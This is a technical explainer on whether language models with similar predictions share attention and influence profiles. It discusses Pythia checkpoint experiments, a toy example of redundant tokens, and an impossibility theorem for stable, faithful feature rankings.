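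Two models can produce similar outputs but work differently inside. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with nearly the same output probabilities but very different internal representations. Attention is also internal, so proving that models with similar outputs have similar attention would require assumptions about how they compute those outputs.

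### Evidence from pairs of models

If the theorem explains the agreement, models with closer logits should have more similar influence. Maiorca and colleagues tested this on 26 pairs of models with a shared tokenizer (15 Pythia, 10 Qwen2.5 and one SmolLM2). For each pair, they measured the average distance between the two models' logits on 100 documents. They first subtracted each model's mean logit at every position, because adding the same number to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

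Model pairs with closer predictions generally had more similar influence scores, with a Spearman correlation of −0.88 between the logit gap and the agreement on influence. The scores were gradient lengths for the actual next word, a substitute for the full measure that takes less compute.

This is weaker support than the figure suggests. Both models in each pair come from the same family, and many pairs share a model, since six Pythia models form 15 pairs. Models of similar size may have similar logits and similar influence for another reason, such as similar ability. The researchers also measured the gap on unchanged text, whereas the theorem requires the logits to stay close after an embedding moves. Agreement on attention fell as the gap grew within each tokenizer group, but the gap did not predict agreement across all 26 pairs.

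Comparing retrained copies of one model would remove the differences in size. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the predictions of copies of Pythia-410M. Two copies had spikes in their training loss, and their predictions differed from the other copies' much more than those differed from one another. The theorem suggests that the influence profiles of these two copies should also differ more from the others', which researchers could check with public models.

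### Evidence from one training run

Maiorca and colleagues also followed Pythia-410M through 28 checkpoints, from random weights to the finished model. They compared the model's attention profile at each checkpoint with the average profile of four trained models from other families.

Agreement rose from near zero at the start of training to 0.84 at the end, so the transformer architecture does not produce the shared profile without training. Agreement stayed near zero until the model's loss fell below 2.51 bits per character, the loss of a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it. A network that predicts no better than a bigram model has probably not yet learned which tokens matter later in a text.

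Most of the rise in agreement came in the first 8,000 of 143,000 training steps. The loss kept falling after that, but agreement rose little further.

The experiment covers one model, one training run and 60 passages of at most 512 tokens. It tracks attention instead of influence, and loss instead of the logit gap. Loss is a rough substitute, because two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) measures the difference between models' predictions directly, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far apart two probability distributions are. Tracking both that divergence and influence through several training runs would test the theorem more closely.

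### Two words that always occur together

Models that make similar predictions may still have different masks, mainly because a model can rely on any one of several redundant words. Suppose two models score how likely an article is to be about Asia, and "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together in their training data. Model A might give "Hong" a weight of 2 and "Kong" a weight of 0, while Model B does the reverse.

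| Words in the text | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only "Hong" | 2 | 0 |
| Only "Kong" | 0 | 2 |

Models A and B give identical scores on every text like those in the training data. But gradients and leave-one-out scores both assign all the influence to "Hong" in Model A and to "Kong" in Model B. The two masks therefore share no tokens, even though each is faithful to its model.

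This is a simple case of a more general result. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that, under a mild assumption, a second classifier can match the first on all realistic data and still have gradients that closely follow almost any chosen explanation. This is possible because realistic data occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. Most directions lead out of that part, and the data do not constrain how a classifier behaves outside it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites less contrived cases from Brunet and colleagues, in which models with nearly identical accuracy assigned attributions of opposite sign to the same feature.

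The theorem excludes the "Hong Kong" case by requiring the models to agree when only one position changes. If the input for "Hong" falls from 1 to 1 − r, Model A's score falls to 2 − 2r while Model B's stays at 2. The scores differ by 2r, so the models cannot satisfy the condition with δ = 0.

The theorem excludes opposite masks only if δ is small relative to the radius R. With R = 0.1, the two scores never differ by more than δ = 0.2, which looks like close agreement. Both models are linear, so M is 0 and the limit on the difference in slopes is 2δ/R = 4. The actual difference is 2, so the theorem permits these opposite masks.

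The theorem therefore assumes that models agree under such changes and does not show that training makes them agree. There is some reason to expect language models to agree. A left-to-right model has to predict the word after "Hong" without access to "Kong". Large collections of text also contain each word without the other, as in "King Kong" and the names of people called Hong. A small set of labelled reviews gives much less evidence about individual words, which may be one reason retrained classifiers often disagree about them.

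Training can also favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If the two words always occur together, gradient descent on a linear model changes both weights by the same amount. Weights that started at 0.1 and −0.1 would end at 1.1 and 0.9, while those of a copy that started at −0.1 and 0.1 would end at 0.9 and 1.1. The copies would give both words similar scores but rank them in opposite orders. Deep networks are not linear, so their copies could differ more.

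### Can one ranking suit every model?

*The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, is about such reversals, mainly in tabular data, where the features are columns such as income and debt. It defines three properties of a ranking.

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has a higher attribution score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
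- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

These terms have special meanings here. Stability covers separately trained models, and completeness is unrelated to whether scores add up to the model's output.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The paper calls this the Rashomon property. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties. The four-step proof below uses the two words from the example.

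1. By assumption, Model A scores "Hong" higher and Model B scores "Kong" higher.
2. A complete ranking has to place one of them first. Suppose it places "Hong" first.
3. A stable ranking must also place "Hong" first for Model B.
4. A ranking faithful to Model B must place "Kong" first, which is a contradiction.

If the ranking places "Kong" first instead, the same contradiction arises with Model A. The authors also checked the proof by computer.

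The proof is so short because the assumption already contains the disagreement. The more informative question is when equally good models rank features in opposite orders, and the paper answers it by looking at the shape of the loss. Suppose the best linear model gives two standardised features weights of 1 and 1. Changing the weights to 1 + a and 1 − a raises the mean squared error by

2a²(1 − ρ)

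where ρ is the correlation between the features. With a = 0.5, the increase is 0.5 for uncorrelated features, 0.05 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.005 at 0.99. Changing the weights in the opposite direction costs the same. When the correlation is high, models with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 or of 0.5 and 1.5 are therefore almost equally accurate. At a correlation of 1, the change costs nothing, as with "Hong" and "Kong".

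Correlated features have unstable rankings only when their importance is also similar. The paper's experiment used 50 tree-based models trained on a breast cancer dataset that describes cell nuclei in patient samples. Two measures of nucleus size, with a correlation of 0.98, changed order in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair of features had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and changed order in only 2%.

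The paper averages the scores of many models and reports a tie when two features' scores are too close to separate. The consensus profile in the census is a similar average. It can be stable and informative about the text, but it does not faithfully describe each model.

### Noise is not retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility* tested copies of DistilBERT fine-tuned with five different seeds to judge whether film-review sentences are positive, in addition to the ten DistilBERT variants with random noise in their attention weights. The table compares how each group ranks tokens by attention. A pair of neighbouring tokens counts as unstable if their order in the ranking flips more than 10% of the time.

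| Variants | Average Spearman correlation | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to attention weights | 0.637 | 88% |
| Fine-tuned, one pass over the data | 0.956 | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned, three passes | 0.965 | 14.5% |

Adding noise to a model's weights differs from retraining because no training follows to correct the damage. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, while fine-tuning changed the weights by about 0.001. The paper interprets the noisy variants as the full range of equally good models, but a variant belongs in that range only if it still predicts well, which random noise does not ensure.

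Noise is also a poor guide to which tokens are unstable. The order of "particularly" and "sharp" flipped in 10% of cases with noise but in 60% after fine-tuning.

All five copies start from the same pretrained weights, so fine-tuning probably understates the effect of retraining from scratch. Even so, "not" and "bad" changed order in 40% of cases, so a mask that selects only one of them could give quite a different impression of the sentence depending on the seed.

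The paper describes these results as preliminary and does not extend its theorem to attention. Some of its results assume that a feature's score is proportional to how much the model uses it, which is not true of attention weights. The theory also relies on groups of correlated columns, which have no clear counterpart among token positions because the word at a given position varies from text to text.

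The four-step contradiction holds without either of these ideas. If two language models rank two tokens of the same prompt in opposite orders, no single complete ranking can be faithful to both. But the paper's arguments that equally good models must produce such reversals do not apply to tokens.

The impossibility result concerns the order of scores, while the theorem of Maiorca and colleagues concerns their size, so the two are compatible. Suppose one model gives "Hong" a share of 0.301 and "Kong" 0.299, and another model swaps these values. Their profiles differ by a total of 0.004, yet no complete ranking is faithful to both models.

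Real models may differ by this little or as much as Models A and B, depending on how they respond when one word changes and the rest of the text stays the same. Researchers could test this with the retrained Pythia copies, which share a tokenizer. The test would replace one word at a time, including redundant words that nearly always occur with another word, and measure how far the copies' predictions move apart. If the predictions stay close even when redundant words are replaced, training has led the copies to use those words in similar ways. If the predictions move apart mainly when those words are replaced, redundancy is a likely source of the differences between the copies' masks.
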